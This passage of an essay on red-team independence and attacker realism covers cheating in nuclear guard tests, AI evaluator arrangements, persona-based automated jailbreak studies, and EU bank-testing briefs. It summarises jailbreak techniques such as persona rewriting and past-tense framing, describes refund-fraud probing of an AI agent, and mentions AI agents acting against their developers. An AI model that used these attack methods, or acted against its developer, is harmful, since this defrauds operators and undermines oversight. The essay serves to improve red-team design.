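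The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) showed that his suspicion was justified. The day before the test, two participating guards were allowed to watch the simulations of all four attacks. They denied that this had affected what they did or what they told the others, but anyone who had watched the simulations could tell from certain early events which attack was under way. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

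Investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that dated back to the mid-1980s. Managers had supposedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover, and replaced weaker guards with better ones. Guards had also taken the batteries out of the laser equipment that registered hits on them, or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

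The evidence for these older stories is much weaker than for June 2003. The inspector general found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute them. Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained its guards on the site's weakest points, which the tests also attacked, so a guard who didn't know this might think someone had leaked the plan. This plausibly explains some of the training, but not the mud on the sensors. One of the two men said that he knew of past tampering and that the company had acted when it caught someone.

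The contract made this easier. Wackenhut helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on how well it performed. The inspector general recommended that the government reconsider whether one contractor should do both jobs.

Nine years later, guards at Y-12 saw another test in advance. After a security breach at the site in July 2012, government inspectors came to test the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) investigated how the guards got the test. The government had emailed it to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. According to the news report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, it then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid. Its heading identified it as a test key, but the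 employees said they had not noticed. The inspector general doubted their claim that nobody meant to cheat but could not disprove it. The email had not said to keep the test secret, and the government should not have sent it through the contractors.

A prediction from simulations run beforehand exposed the 2003 test. Without it, the four victories would have looked like good news. An AI developer could use the same check by asking people outside the product team to estimate the attack success rate before a test. A success rate far below the estimate may mean the defence has improved, but it is also a reason to ask whether the developers had seen the attacks.

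### The Navy's Red Cell and lost trust

A team can be fully independent of the people it tests and still fail if those people can no longer trust it. In 1984 Vice Admiral James Lyons, a deputy chief of naval operations, had Commander Richard Marcinko set up a small unit to test how well naval bases could resist terrorists. Marcinko had been the first commander of SEAL Team Six, the Navy's counterterrorism unit, and recruited many of his men from it. The new unit, known as Red Cell, broke into bases, planted dummy bombs and took mock hostages, often on film.

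Red Cell's problem was its conduct, and it was unlikely to become too friendly with base commanders. During a 1986 exercise at the Seal Beach weapons station in California, its men seized Ronald Sheridan, a civilian security official, who later sued, alleging that they had beaten him. In 1990 a federal jury convicted Marcinko of conspiring to defraud the government over a purchase of grenades. In his memoir, he presented the case as revenge by admirals he had embarrassed.

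Whether or not that was true, commanders who disliked Red Cell's findings could now talk about its behaviour instead. The unit had high-level protection while Lyons was in the job, but the Defense Science Board's formula was independence *with accountability*, and Red Cell had too little accountability. An AI red team would risk the same reaction if its testers read real customers' messages or published a working attack before the developer could fix the flaw. The developer would have a legitimate complaint and could use it to avoid discussing the flaw.

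### Red teams inside AI companies

There is still little research on AI red teams as parts of organisations. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red teaming on generative AI. The obstacles they described were often organisational, including resistance from colleagues and inertia. The researchers found that vulnerable red teamers were marginalised, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after the product was released. They recommend making red teaming part of the whole development process and basing more of it on research with users.

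This looks more like what happened to the missile defence teams than like capture. The interviewees described their work having too little effect, or not being asked about the people most likely to be harmed, more than they described managers telling them what to find. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, and red teamers may overrate findings that their colleagues had good reasons to set aside. A count of how many serious findings led to a change before release would be better evidence.

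One response is to use outside evaluators, who do not depend on the developer for promotion but do need its permission to see anything important. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

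OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The four organisations in OpenAI's arrangement are less likely to all miss the same problem, and the others can continue if one falls out with the company. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR's staff a better chance of noticing a problem nobody asked them to look for. An agreed scope can hide such a problem, much as exercise control did in Millennium Challenge. A request for delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse.

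METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change and that the bank cannot dismiss. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. They resemble the Navy's submarine analysts in how much they can see, but nobody above Anthropic has promised to act on what they report.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

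Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

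The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Each side accuses the other of something on the Defense Science Board's list. OpenAI says the researchers leaked, which destroys the trust that lets a company show its critics anything. The researchers say OpenAI is making its internal critics less independent. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the researchers told METR and what the policies allowed.

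Both accounts could be partly true. A company can enforce a real confidentiality rule and still frighten employees who haven't broken it, particularly if they don't know what it forbids. OpenAI's agreement with METR and the other assessors came about a month later. Its value will depend partly on whether employees have written guidance on what they may tell an assessor without first asking a manager.

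### The case for putting red teamers in ordinary units

Some soldiers want red teamers to be closer to the people they challenge. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) argues that the US Army should have trained red teamers in its divisions, brigades and battalions to help with planning from the start as an extra duty. A search of the Army's personnel system in September 2024 found only 235 red team positions across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve. The Army stopped funding its red team school in 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other things.

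Oren mostly discusses people who question a plan's assumptions, not people who play the enemy. His best argument is that a separate team often sees a plan only when it is nearly finished, while a colleague in the room can question an assumption on the first day, when it is still very easy to change. After Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command similarly told the Defense Science Board that it wanted red teams involved before large sums, and therefore people's careers, depended on a concept.

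The evidence that embedding improves results is weaker. Oren relies on historical examples, such as the deception before the Normandy landings, and on interviews, including one with a retired general about the 1989 invasion of Panama. He does not compare units with trained red teamers to similar units without them.

He also doesn't discuss the obvious objection, which is capture. An officer who does red teaming as an extra duty still has a main job, and the commander whose plan he criticises may also write his performance report. The Defense Science Board described a civilian version of the problem, in which an engineer on a red team finds it hard to challenge the chief engineer, for whom he has worked and will soon work again.

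Embedded red teamers and separate red teams suit different jobs. A red teamer inside a product team can find faults early, explain them to people who trust her and check the repairs. She should not decide alone whether the product is safe to release, because she has helped to build it and her colleagues are waiting for the answer. A separate team can do the final test, with full access to her findings, and report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the release date. The embedded red teamer can then work closely with her colleagues, since nobody relies on her to be independent.

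### Signs of capture that an outsider could check

An outsider usually cannot tell whether an attacker held back. But capture often leaves traces in contracts, dated drafts and job histories, which an auditor or journalist could examine. Each of the following signs is worth asking about, though it can have an innocent explanation.

- The description of the attacker becomes weaker after the blue side comments on it, although nobody has learned anything new about real attackers in the meantime.
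- The company that supplies the attackers also earns money from the defence, or the people who manage the attackers regularly move into jobs on the blue side.
- The people taking the test helped to plan it, or received the schedule or the scenarios earlier than they needed them.
- The defence does far better than independent forecasts made before the test, and nobody investigates why.
- Serious findings rarely change anything. The Air Force's red team counted itself successful when its data altered a development plan or a purchase, and an AI developer could publish a similar count.
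- The rules that protect the team's independence are voluntary promises, and no one outside the organisation can check or enforce them.
- Critical reports come out later than favourable ones, or with more redactions. An outsider can compare the date when testing ended, the date of the product's release and the date of the report.

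## Playing an attacker with different aims, knowledge and limits

Even a team under no pressure from the side it tests can misrepresent the enemy through mirror-imaging. This happens when players guess the enemy's next move from their own idea of what is sensible.

Skilled red teamers are especially likely to give the attacker they are playing their own aims, knowledge and limits. They know the system, they have a deadline, and failure has few consequences for them. A novice tries things that an expert knows can't work, misunderstands a useful answer and gives up just before succeeding. Experts playing a novice tend to leave out these mistakes, often without noticing. Psychologists call the underlying problem the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone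 who knows less.

Fanatics are hard to play for a different reason. A fanatic may choose a target for its symbolic value when an easier one would do more damage, or accept a plan that ends in his own arrest. A professional playing him will keep wanting to improve the plan. A patient criminal may spend months preparing, which a tester with a two-week contract can't do.

Training helps only so much, as the American battalion that played the Soviets in 1979 found.

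### The parts of a persona

A persona has at least six parts: aims, knowledge, resources, patience, culture and risk tolerance. A team can get one right and another badly wrong. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds, and a red team plays a fraudster who wants refunds for goods he has kept.

A tester whose real aim is to show that the agent is unsafe may be pleased when it insults a customer or reveals its instructions. A fraudster instead wants a refund that looks like good customer service, and a test that checks only for forbidden language won't count that refund as a failure.

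A tester who knows more than the attacker he is playing will attack too efficiently. If he has read the design, he knows that a person reviews every refund above £200, so he asks for £190. An outsider would have to find the limit by asking for too much, which gives the shop a chance to notice him. Extra knowledge can also distort the scoring. If the worry is that a model will help a beginner make something dangerous, an expert may fill in a missing step without thinking and call the model's answer dangerous, although a beginner could not have used it.

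Resources include money, accounts, software and accomplices. If the real fraudster has a friend in the returns depot, a team that can only type messages to the agent will miss attacks that rely on that friend. A team whose patience differs from the fraudster's may completely misjudge a defence. A fraudster might shop honestly for three months to build a good record, while a team with two weeks has to use new accounts and will report that the shop's checks on new accounts work well, even though the fraudster's older account would avoid them.

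An attacker's tolerance of risk can change the result even when the attack is realistic. Suppose two attackers use the same attack on the same agent, and each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. A fraudster who stops after three refusals, for fear of losing his account, succeeds about 6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98³). An automated attacker that tries 100 times succeeds about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

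Culture includes language, what sounds like an ordinary complaint, whom people trust and which targets they care about. A team that writes only in fluent British English won't find out whether the agent is easier to fool in Tagalog, or whether a story that seems suspicious in London is routine in Manila.

### Withholding information and hiring native speakers

The simplest way to stop testers from using information the attacker would lack is to withhold it. The American missile defence programme withheld such information from the young engineers it asked to build countermeasures, and it deliberately chose people with no special expertise in the subject. By 2003 it had run more than a dozen of these projects, with new participants each time, so nobody stayed long enough to become a specialist.

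Several of their devices reached flight tests, some of them scaled down, but the Defense Science Board does not say whether any would have beaten the defences. The engineers were beginners only in a narrow sense, since they had recent degrees and a government paid for their materials. The projects may also have had little influence, and even a realistic imitation of an amateur attacker is of little use if the designers keep ignoring amateurs.

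The all-British team, which worked only from foreign and unclassified American sources, was sensibly designed, but the board reports no results that would show whether the design worked. British engineers share a language and much of their professional culture with American ones, so although the arrangement controlled what the team knew, it probably did little to change how its members thought.

The US Army hires role players to represent local culture at its training centres. Its regulation for the centres describes "cultural role players", who have experience of a particular country or region and are typically native speakers of its language. They play governors, mayors, police chiefs and religious leaders. Other role players provide only the language, and can be linguists with high test scores. The regulation requires both kinds, especially when a unit is rehearsing for a real deployment.

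However, the regulation lists these people as civilians on the battlefield, and American soldiers still play most of the enemy's troops. A visiting officer may negotiate with a mayor played by someone who grew up in the region, then fight a general played by someone who learned about it from a manual. Using native speakers doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone who emigrated twenty years ago may remember a country that has since changed, and a former teacher doesn't necessarily know how a militia commander thinks.

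### Giving personas to automated attackers

AI researchers have tried to get some of this variety by giving an automated attacker a persona. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started with RainbowPlus, an existing program that uses a model to rewrite harmful requests to suit different kinds of risk and styles of attack, and added a persona to the rewriting model's instructions.

The researchers wrote four personas by hand. Two were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model generated a new persona for each request, scored how well the new and current personas suited the request, and kept the better one. Each run produced 2,000 rewritten requests. GPT-4o rewrote the requests, answered them and judged whether its answers were unsafe.

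*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six target models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table gives attack success rates from both studies and the 2026 variety scores, which are higher when the attacks share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, 2025 (one model) | Success, 2026 (six models) | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% | 0.55 |
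| Historical revisionist | 28% | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16% | 0.67 |

The expert personas clearly raised the success rate in both studies. The two handwritten ordinary users had a small advantage in the 2025 study, but it disappeared when the researchers tested more models. The 2026 study suggests that a stated motive makes attacks more successful, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the expert and ordinary personas differed in several ways at once.

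None of these numbers measures how realistic the personas are. According to the 2025 paper, its method is "not designed to realistically emulate" the strategies that human red teamers with the same backgrounds would use. The historical revisionist persona, for example, did well largely by setting harmful requests in the past, a trick already on RainbowPlus's list of attack styles. Its score is evidence that the trick works on these models, but a real revisionist might mostly want help writing false history.

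The variety score compares the attacks with one another, so a higher score isn't evidence of fidelity either. Fidelity depends on how the attacks compare with what real attackers do. Crude caricatures of a pensioner and a teenager could produce very different attacks without resembling any real pensioner or teenager. The method is still useful for discovery.

The 2026 study also observed 11 professional AI testers as they wrote their own personas. All but one wrote about themselves, usually including their hobbies and sometimes their jobs or where they grew up. This is almost literally mirror-imaging, although nobody had asked them to imitate a particular criminal. Those who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to make the requests harmful, and one said they "kept pulling back". Harmful requests were easier to write for an invented character.

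One participant thought most of the rewritten requests sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than one of its members. Another wanted the program to work out each persona's goal, so that a journalist, for instance, would try to expose wrongdoing or protect a source. Participants who kept editing the program's attacks had more successes, and those who wrote more personas had fewer. With only 11 participants, this pattern could easily be misleading, but it suggests that a red teamer may do better to develop one attacker than to create many.

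### How well language models imitate people

Research on ordinary people gives a better idea of how far to trust a model's impersonation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each volunteer's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic choices and other subjects. They then compared the model's answers with each volunteer's own in 19 new studies.

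The average correlation between the imitations' answers and the real volunteers' answers was about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match in how people differ from one another and 0 no relationship. On a separate accuracy measure, the model scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. A model that received only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, scored 0.746. Giving the model hundreds of each volunteer's other answers therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, though it did help the model rank people. The imitations were less varied than the real volunteers on 154 of 164 measures, and they tended to be too rational and too well informed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

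*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested how well models imitate people's answers to personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. A model can get a low error by giving everybody roughly typical answers. A red team that checked its simulated attackers only by average error could therefore end up with a hundred named criminals who all behave the same way.

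Models playing customers are also easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers of an AI agent for an airline and a shop. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulation scored 76, while people compared with other people scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

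*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. If a simulated fraudster has the same flaws, the shop will learn little about how its agent copes with someone who is angry, vague and persistent.

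Safety training may make it especially hard for models to play selfish characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The average fidelity score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed but good people and egoists, and models often replaced deceit with crude aggression. Another model did the scoring, and fictional characters are a poor guide to real criminals. But the findings may still apply to playing fraudsters, who are usually closer to egoists than to villains and depend on deceit.

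Models also struggle to portray hesitation. *PersonaArena* (2026) found that they played ordinary, undecided people worse than dramatic ones, often by exaggerating a single trait. They would have difficulty playing a bookkeeper who is half thinking about stealing from her employer and might be put off by one awkward question.

### Playing someone who knows less

Most attackers know less about AI systems than the people who test those systems, so an automated attacker must be able to play someone less informed or less able than the model behind it. Zhang tested whether models can play someone less informed, using characters in 480 short game scenes. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and can understand it, but should not use the information. Each scene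 had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, which made it possible to subtract lucky guesses.

Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't have understood or heard more often than guessing would explain. The gap was 67 percentage points for speech in a language they didn't know and 72 points for speech they couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive, so they had usually not misread the scene. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the mistake, but small details could affect this. When Zhang changed the format of the instructions, the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from zero to 21 points.

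Giving the models only what the character could observe reduced the leak to zero. The missile defence programme used the same remedy on its engineers, though with much weaker evidence behind it. An automated attacker playing an outsider should therefore never receive the target's private instructions or a description of its filters, even with an order to ignore them.

General ability is harder to withhold, because it is built into the model. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) told three small open-weight models to answer exam questions as people at six levels of education, from a kindergarten child to a university teacher. The models could imitate how their characters talk, but they correctly answered 81 to 90 per cent of the questions above their character's level. A model playing an unskilled attacker might therefore write like a beginner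 but still use the target's answers with expert skill.

Telling the models to answer "I don't know" when a question was too hard cut this to 37 per cent for one model and 43 per cent for another, but had almost no effect on the third. Combining detailed limits with a ready-made opening to the model's answer brought the third model down to 25 per cent. However, its accuracy on questions the character *should* have been able to answer also fell, from 88 to 51 per cent. The model had become worse at both kinds of question, which is not how a real beginner differs from an expert.

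A more promising approach is to ask the model to predict what a person would do instead of playing that person. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models playing pupils performed at roughly the same level whichever pupil they played. They got about 50 per cent on a set of Chinese primary school questions where real pupils averaged 83, and about 82 per cent on a Brazilian exam where real students averaged 39. When the researchers instead gave the model a pupil's record and asked it to predict, in the third person, what that pupil would do next, the averages became 83 and 38 per cent.

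The model can use its full knowledge for this, because predicting where the pupil will go wrong requires knowing the right method. It still matched only 61 to 75 per cent of individual results. An AI laboratory could try the same with records of accounts it has banned, asking the model to predict what each user would do after a refusal. The predictions would have the same gaps as the records, and Jiang and colleagues tested the method only on pupils.

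### Preparing for the strongest attacker

Some defenders would consider it a waste of effort to play attackers with different aims, knowledge and limits. They would argue that a system that can stop the most capable attacker can stop everyone else, so the team should attack as hard as it can.

Planning for the strongest attacker is right when attackers differ only in strength and the same defence works against all of them, as was nearly true of the Navy's submarines. It is also right when a single successful attack would be a disaster and the defence barely inconveniences honest users. For example, a company protecting its model's weights from theft should plan for highly skilled thieves.

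A team playing a brilliant attacker may spend all its time on an ingenious method and never test the obvious ones a mediocre attacker would try. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team concluded that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. Gradients measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and some of the most sophisticated attacks depend on them. Microsoft's testers found that simple methods such as handwritten prompts often worked well enough, and recommended prioritizing them because real attackers are more likely to use them.

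Attackers also differ in their aims, as well as their skill. North Korean operatives used AI to get and keep remote jobs, and a defence that blocked every known jailbreak would not have stopped them.

Preparing for the strongest attacker can also lead a company to choose the wrong defence. Stopping a fraudster with perfectly forged receipts, several accomplices and a year to spare might require a shop to give up automatic refunds. If most of the shop's real fraudsters are impatient people with one account, a two-day delay on large refunds might discourage them, and honest customers would still get their money. A red team playing the patient fraudster would wait two days and report that the delay was useless.

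The shop needs evidence that its fraudsters are impatient, because a product team that doesn't want to change anything has a reason to assume a weak attacker. The shop also has to tell its red team, preferably in writing, how long the fraudster will wait.

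## Briefing the attackers

A red team needs to know how long its fraudster will wait, and much else besides. A brief is the document that tells the team whom to play and within what limits. Where it leaves a gap, testers will usually fill it with their own habits. A good brief settles seven things:

- who the attacker is
- what the attacker wants, and what would count as success
- what the attacker knows at the start
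- what money, accounts, tools and helpers the attacker can use
- what the testers must not do, for safety or legal reasons
- when the attacker would give up
- what evidence supports each line.

Most of these are parts of a persona, but the safety limits apply to the testers, so the brief should list them separately. Otherwise, if testers are forbidden to bribe employees, someone reading the results a year later could easily conclude that the attacker wouldn't bribe them either.

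### From threat report to joint review

The most developed system in use for briefing attackers is the one for testing European banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important banks, and some other financial firms, to let testers attack their live systems, normally at least once every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. It follows TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018 as a framework for tests based on threat intelligence. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), only the act and the regulation are binding, and the framework explains how to comply with them.

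Each test involves five groups. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the bank, and testers then play those attackers. A small control team inside the bank manages the test without telling the bank's defenders. Test managers from the supervising authority follow every stage.

The intelligence company usually spends about four weeks on its research. It looks for whatever an attacker could learn about the bank, such as leaked passwords or employees' posts about their work. It also profiles the likely attackers, including their motives and usual methods. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) asks the company to state the period its research covers, support each motive with evidence and explain why it left other attackers out.

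These are good rules for any brief, though the guidance's own example doesn't quite follow them. It describes an invented group, working for an unnamed country, that shut down a payment processor for two weeks. It then states as fact that the country has ordered the group to find a way into European payment institutions. The outage is evidence that the group can do such damage, but nothing in the example supports the claim about the order. A reader would need to know whether that claim came from an intercepted message or an analyst's guess.

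The company uses this research to draft a list of scenarios, generally at least six, and the head of the bank's control team chooses three or more. Together, the chosen scenarios must include threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. Because a bank might choose easy attackers, much as the nuclear industry argued for a weaker one, the test managers advise on the choice and the authority must approve the finished threat report.

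The testers turn the scenarios into a plan. For each scenario, they describe the attacker's motives, goals and "flags", the specific objectives the testers will try to reach inside the bank's systems. They also list the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. The control team and the authority must approve the plan and any later changes, which makes it harder to rewrite the rules halfway through, as the controllers did in Millennium Challenge.

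The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) tells testers not to treat the scenarios as a script, and to look for another route when one fails. If they still can't advance, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next layer of defences. The testers must list every leg-up in their report. Otherwise the bank's directors might read that the testers reached the payment system and not realise that the bank had helped them get there.

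When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders then write their own, matching what they noticed to what the testers did. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it step by step. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, where they can explore attacks that the testers had no time to try. The bank must then write a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

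### Separation, secrecy and time

One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but the regulation requires it to keep the two groups separate, and the intelligence staff must not report to the testers. They also can't work on the bank's defences at the same time. The European Commission still allows contact between the two groups. Testers comment on the draft threat report and judge which scenarios are feasible, and the intelligence staff remain available during the attack. The separation matters because testers who wrote their own brief could describe the attacker they already knew how to play.

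The secrecy rules are stricter. Only people who need to know may learn of the test, and where possible they refer to it by a code name. The Commission reasons that defenders who expect a test will probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. If the defenders discover the attack, the control team must propose a way to continue in secret. A bank whose defenders knew about the test in advance, as the guards at Y-12 did, may not receive the certificate showing that it has met the requirement.

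The 12-week minimum comes from experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests. If a test can't otherwise continue, the authority may let the testers and defenders finish it together. That time counts towards the 12 weeks, so a test can meet the minimum with less than 12 weeks of secret attack.

Neither the threat report nor the test plan has to include when the attacker would give up. This makes some sense for banks, because the tests are mainly about sophisticated attackers, and a group working for a government may not give up. Leg-ups are also meant to keep the attack going after a real attacker might have stopped, so that the bank learns about its inner defences. But leaving this out would be a serious flaw in a brief about small-time criminals attacking a shop, because their impatience may be the shop's best protection.

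AI developers could not easily copy the timetable either. Preparation can take six months, the research, planning and attack at least another four, and the closing stages four more. By the time the bank has its repair plan, more than a year may have passed, and an AI developer might have replaced the model several times. Developers could more easily borrow the sequence, which is to research the attacker, get someone independent to approve the brief, attack without warning the defenders, and review the results with them afterwards.

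### The charge that AI red teams skip the threat model

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams put little effort into describing realistic attackers. It says AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, which tests computer systems through simulated attacks. Cyber red teams have established ways to describe attackers and agree on rules before a test.

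Their main evidence is an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the test, a scan of the target or an analysis of its vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.

The count is weak evidence about what the laboratories' own teams do, because company teams publish only some of their work and a researcher with a new attack to describe has little reason to write about the planning meeting. It does suggest that researchers get little credit for describing the attacker well.

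The mistakes that Sinha and colleagues describe are easier to check for. One is testing only the model, which Majumdar and colleagues also criticised. Another is overlooking an easier way to reach the same goal. A jailbreak that produces text anyone could have found with a web search gives a criminal almost no help, but a team may still count it as a success.

Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams define a threat model as specifically as possible and keep to it. Teams should also profile attackers using threat intelligence and the system's own records, and update the profiles frequently. They should then concentrate on the most important vulnerabilities, judged by the harm they could cause and how likely someone is to exploit them. The organisation under test should agree the rules beforehand, protect honest testers from legal action and let them publish after a grace period.

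These recommendations are sensible, but the advice about likelihood is hard to follow for a new product. A company that has just released the first AI agent of its kind has no record of attacks on similar products, whereas a bank can look up how often criminals have attacked other banks.

### Threats without a track record

Some people believe that AI differs so much from other software that borrowed methods would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software around it. That is a good reason to test the whole system, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection that nobody can base a profile on past attacks if there haven't been any.

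There is usually a record of how attackers behave even when their method is new, so the objection holds for methods but not for the people using them. Shops dealt with refund fraud for decades before they had AI agents, so they know roughly what fraudsters want, how much they spend and how they react to a refusal. The laboratories' reports on misuse can provide some of the missing information.

Attackers are harder to brief when the worry is that an AI agent will act against its developer's wishes, because the software itself is the adversary and there are few past cases to learn from. Sinha and colleagues see a parallel with insider threats. Following that parallel, a brief could list what the agent can access, as it would for an untrustworthy employee, and mark every statement about the agent's aims as an assumption.

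Sinha and colleagues, like the banks, would let red teams go beyond copying past attacks. The ECB's guidance tells intelligence companies to forecast what an attacker will try next rather than rely only on historical data. One of the scenarios a bank chooses may also be a "scenario X", which involves a threat that nobody has seen yet. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as long as the models are comprehensive and grounded in reality.

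Speculation can also improve the evidence. According to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force's red team worked out what a future enemy could build, then told the intelligence agencies what signs to look for. An AI developer's testers could do the same for its abuse monitors. If testers find a new way to get false refunds, the monitors can search old conversations for anyone who has already tried it, and the next brief can include the results.

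### How much to tell the attackers

The Defense Science Board called the level of access a "control variable", which a red team's organisers can adjust. The missile defence agencies had tried both extremes, with "threat-based" teams that worked largely apart from the system's designers and "capability-based" teams that constantly needed details from them. The capability-based teams studied the designers' assumptions about the enemy as closely as they studied the equipment.

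A team working from outside can find attacks that need no inside knowledge, including some the designers overlooked because they were focused on how the system is supposed to work. It will probably miss a flaw that is visible only in the design documents, and it may waste weeks on one the engineers have already fixed. A team with full access can find the hidden flaw and notice bad assumptions, such as that every fraudster will come through the chat window. But its success is poor evidence that an outsider would find the same flaw.

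If one team has to do both jobs, it should start without details of the design and receive them later, because people can't forget what they have read. The ECB raises a similar problem with using a bank's own employees as testers, since they already know what the bank can detect. The largest banks must hire outsiders for this work.

Automated attackers make the comparison easier, because a developer can give the defence's design to one copy of the attacker and withhold it from another. When Nasr and colleagues did this with one defence, keeping the design secret gave it a little protection.

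Under the ECB's rule, a bank may give testers extra information, but it should be information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or ethical limits. The shop can use the same rule to make up for a short test. If a fraudster would spend three months building a good customer record, the shop can give its testers accounts that already have one. It should not give them the fraud filter's settings unless there is reason to think the fraudster could get those too.

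### A brief for a small fraud group

Larkfield is an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances. Its AI agent answers customers, arranges replacements and pays small refunds without human approval. A fraud analyst who works on neither the agent nor the red team wrote this brief on 1 December 2026, and it expires on 1 March 2027.

| Question | Brief | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is attacking? | Three friends who resell appliances. One has worked in a call centre, and none can write software. | Nine of the 34 refund frauds that Larkfield investigated from January to September 2026 involved similar groups. |
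| What do they want? | Refunds or replacements they aren't owed, worth about £1,000 a month, without attracting attention. | The same nine cases. The monthly figure is an estimate from the three largest. |
| What do they know? | The public returns policy and whatever an ordinary customer sees. They don't know the agent's instructions or refund limit. | An inference. Investigators found no sign of inside information. |
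| What can they use? | Eight accounts, three addresses, £400 for real purchases and an ordinary chatbot to help with writing. | The groups used between 3 and 11 accounts. The chatbot is an assumption. |
| When do they give up? | They abandon an account after two refusals, and the shop after six weeks or when they run out of accounts. | Weak. The records show when people stopped, but not why. |
| What counts as success? | The agent approves a refund or replacement they aren't owed, and staff don't reverse it within seven days. | Larkfield's finance team chose the definition. |
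| What must testers not do? | Use real customers' accounts or data, move real money, contact delivery companies or threaten staff. They stop if their work affects a real customer. | Larkfield's safety and legal rules, which are not evidence about fraudsters. |

The brief leaves out dishonest employees and professional hackers, who need briefs of their own. It also leaves out lone customers who lie about a single order, because Larkfield accepts those losses. The ban on contacting delivery companies limits what the results can show, because a real group might have a friend who drives for one.

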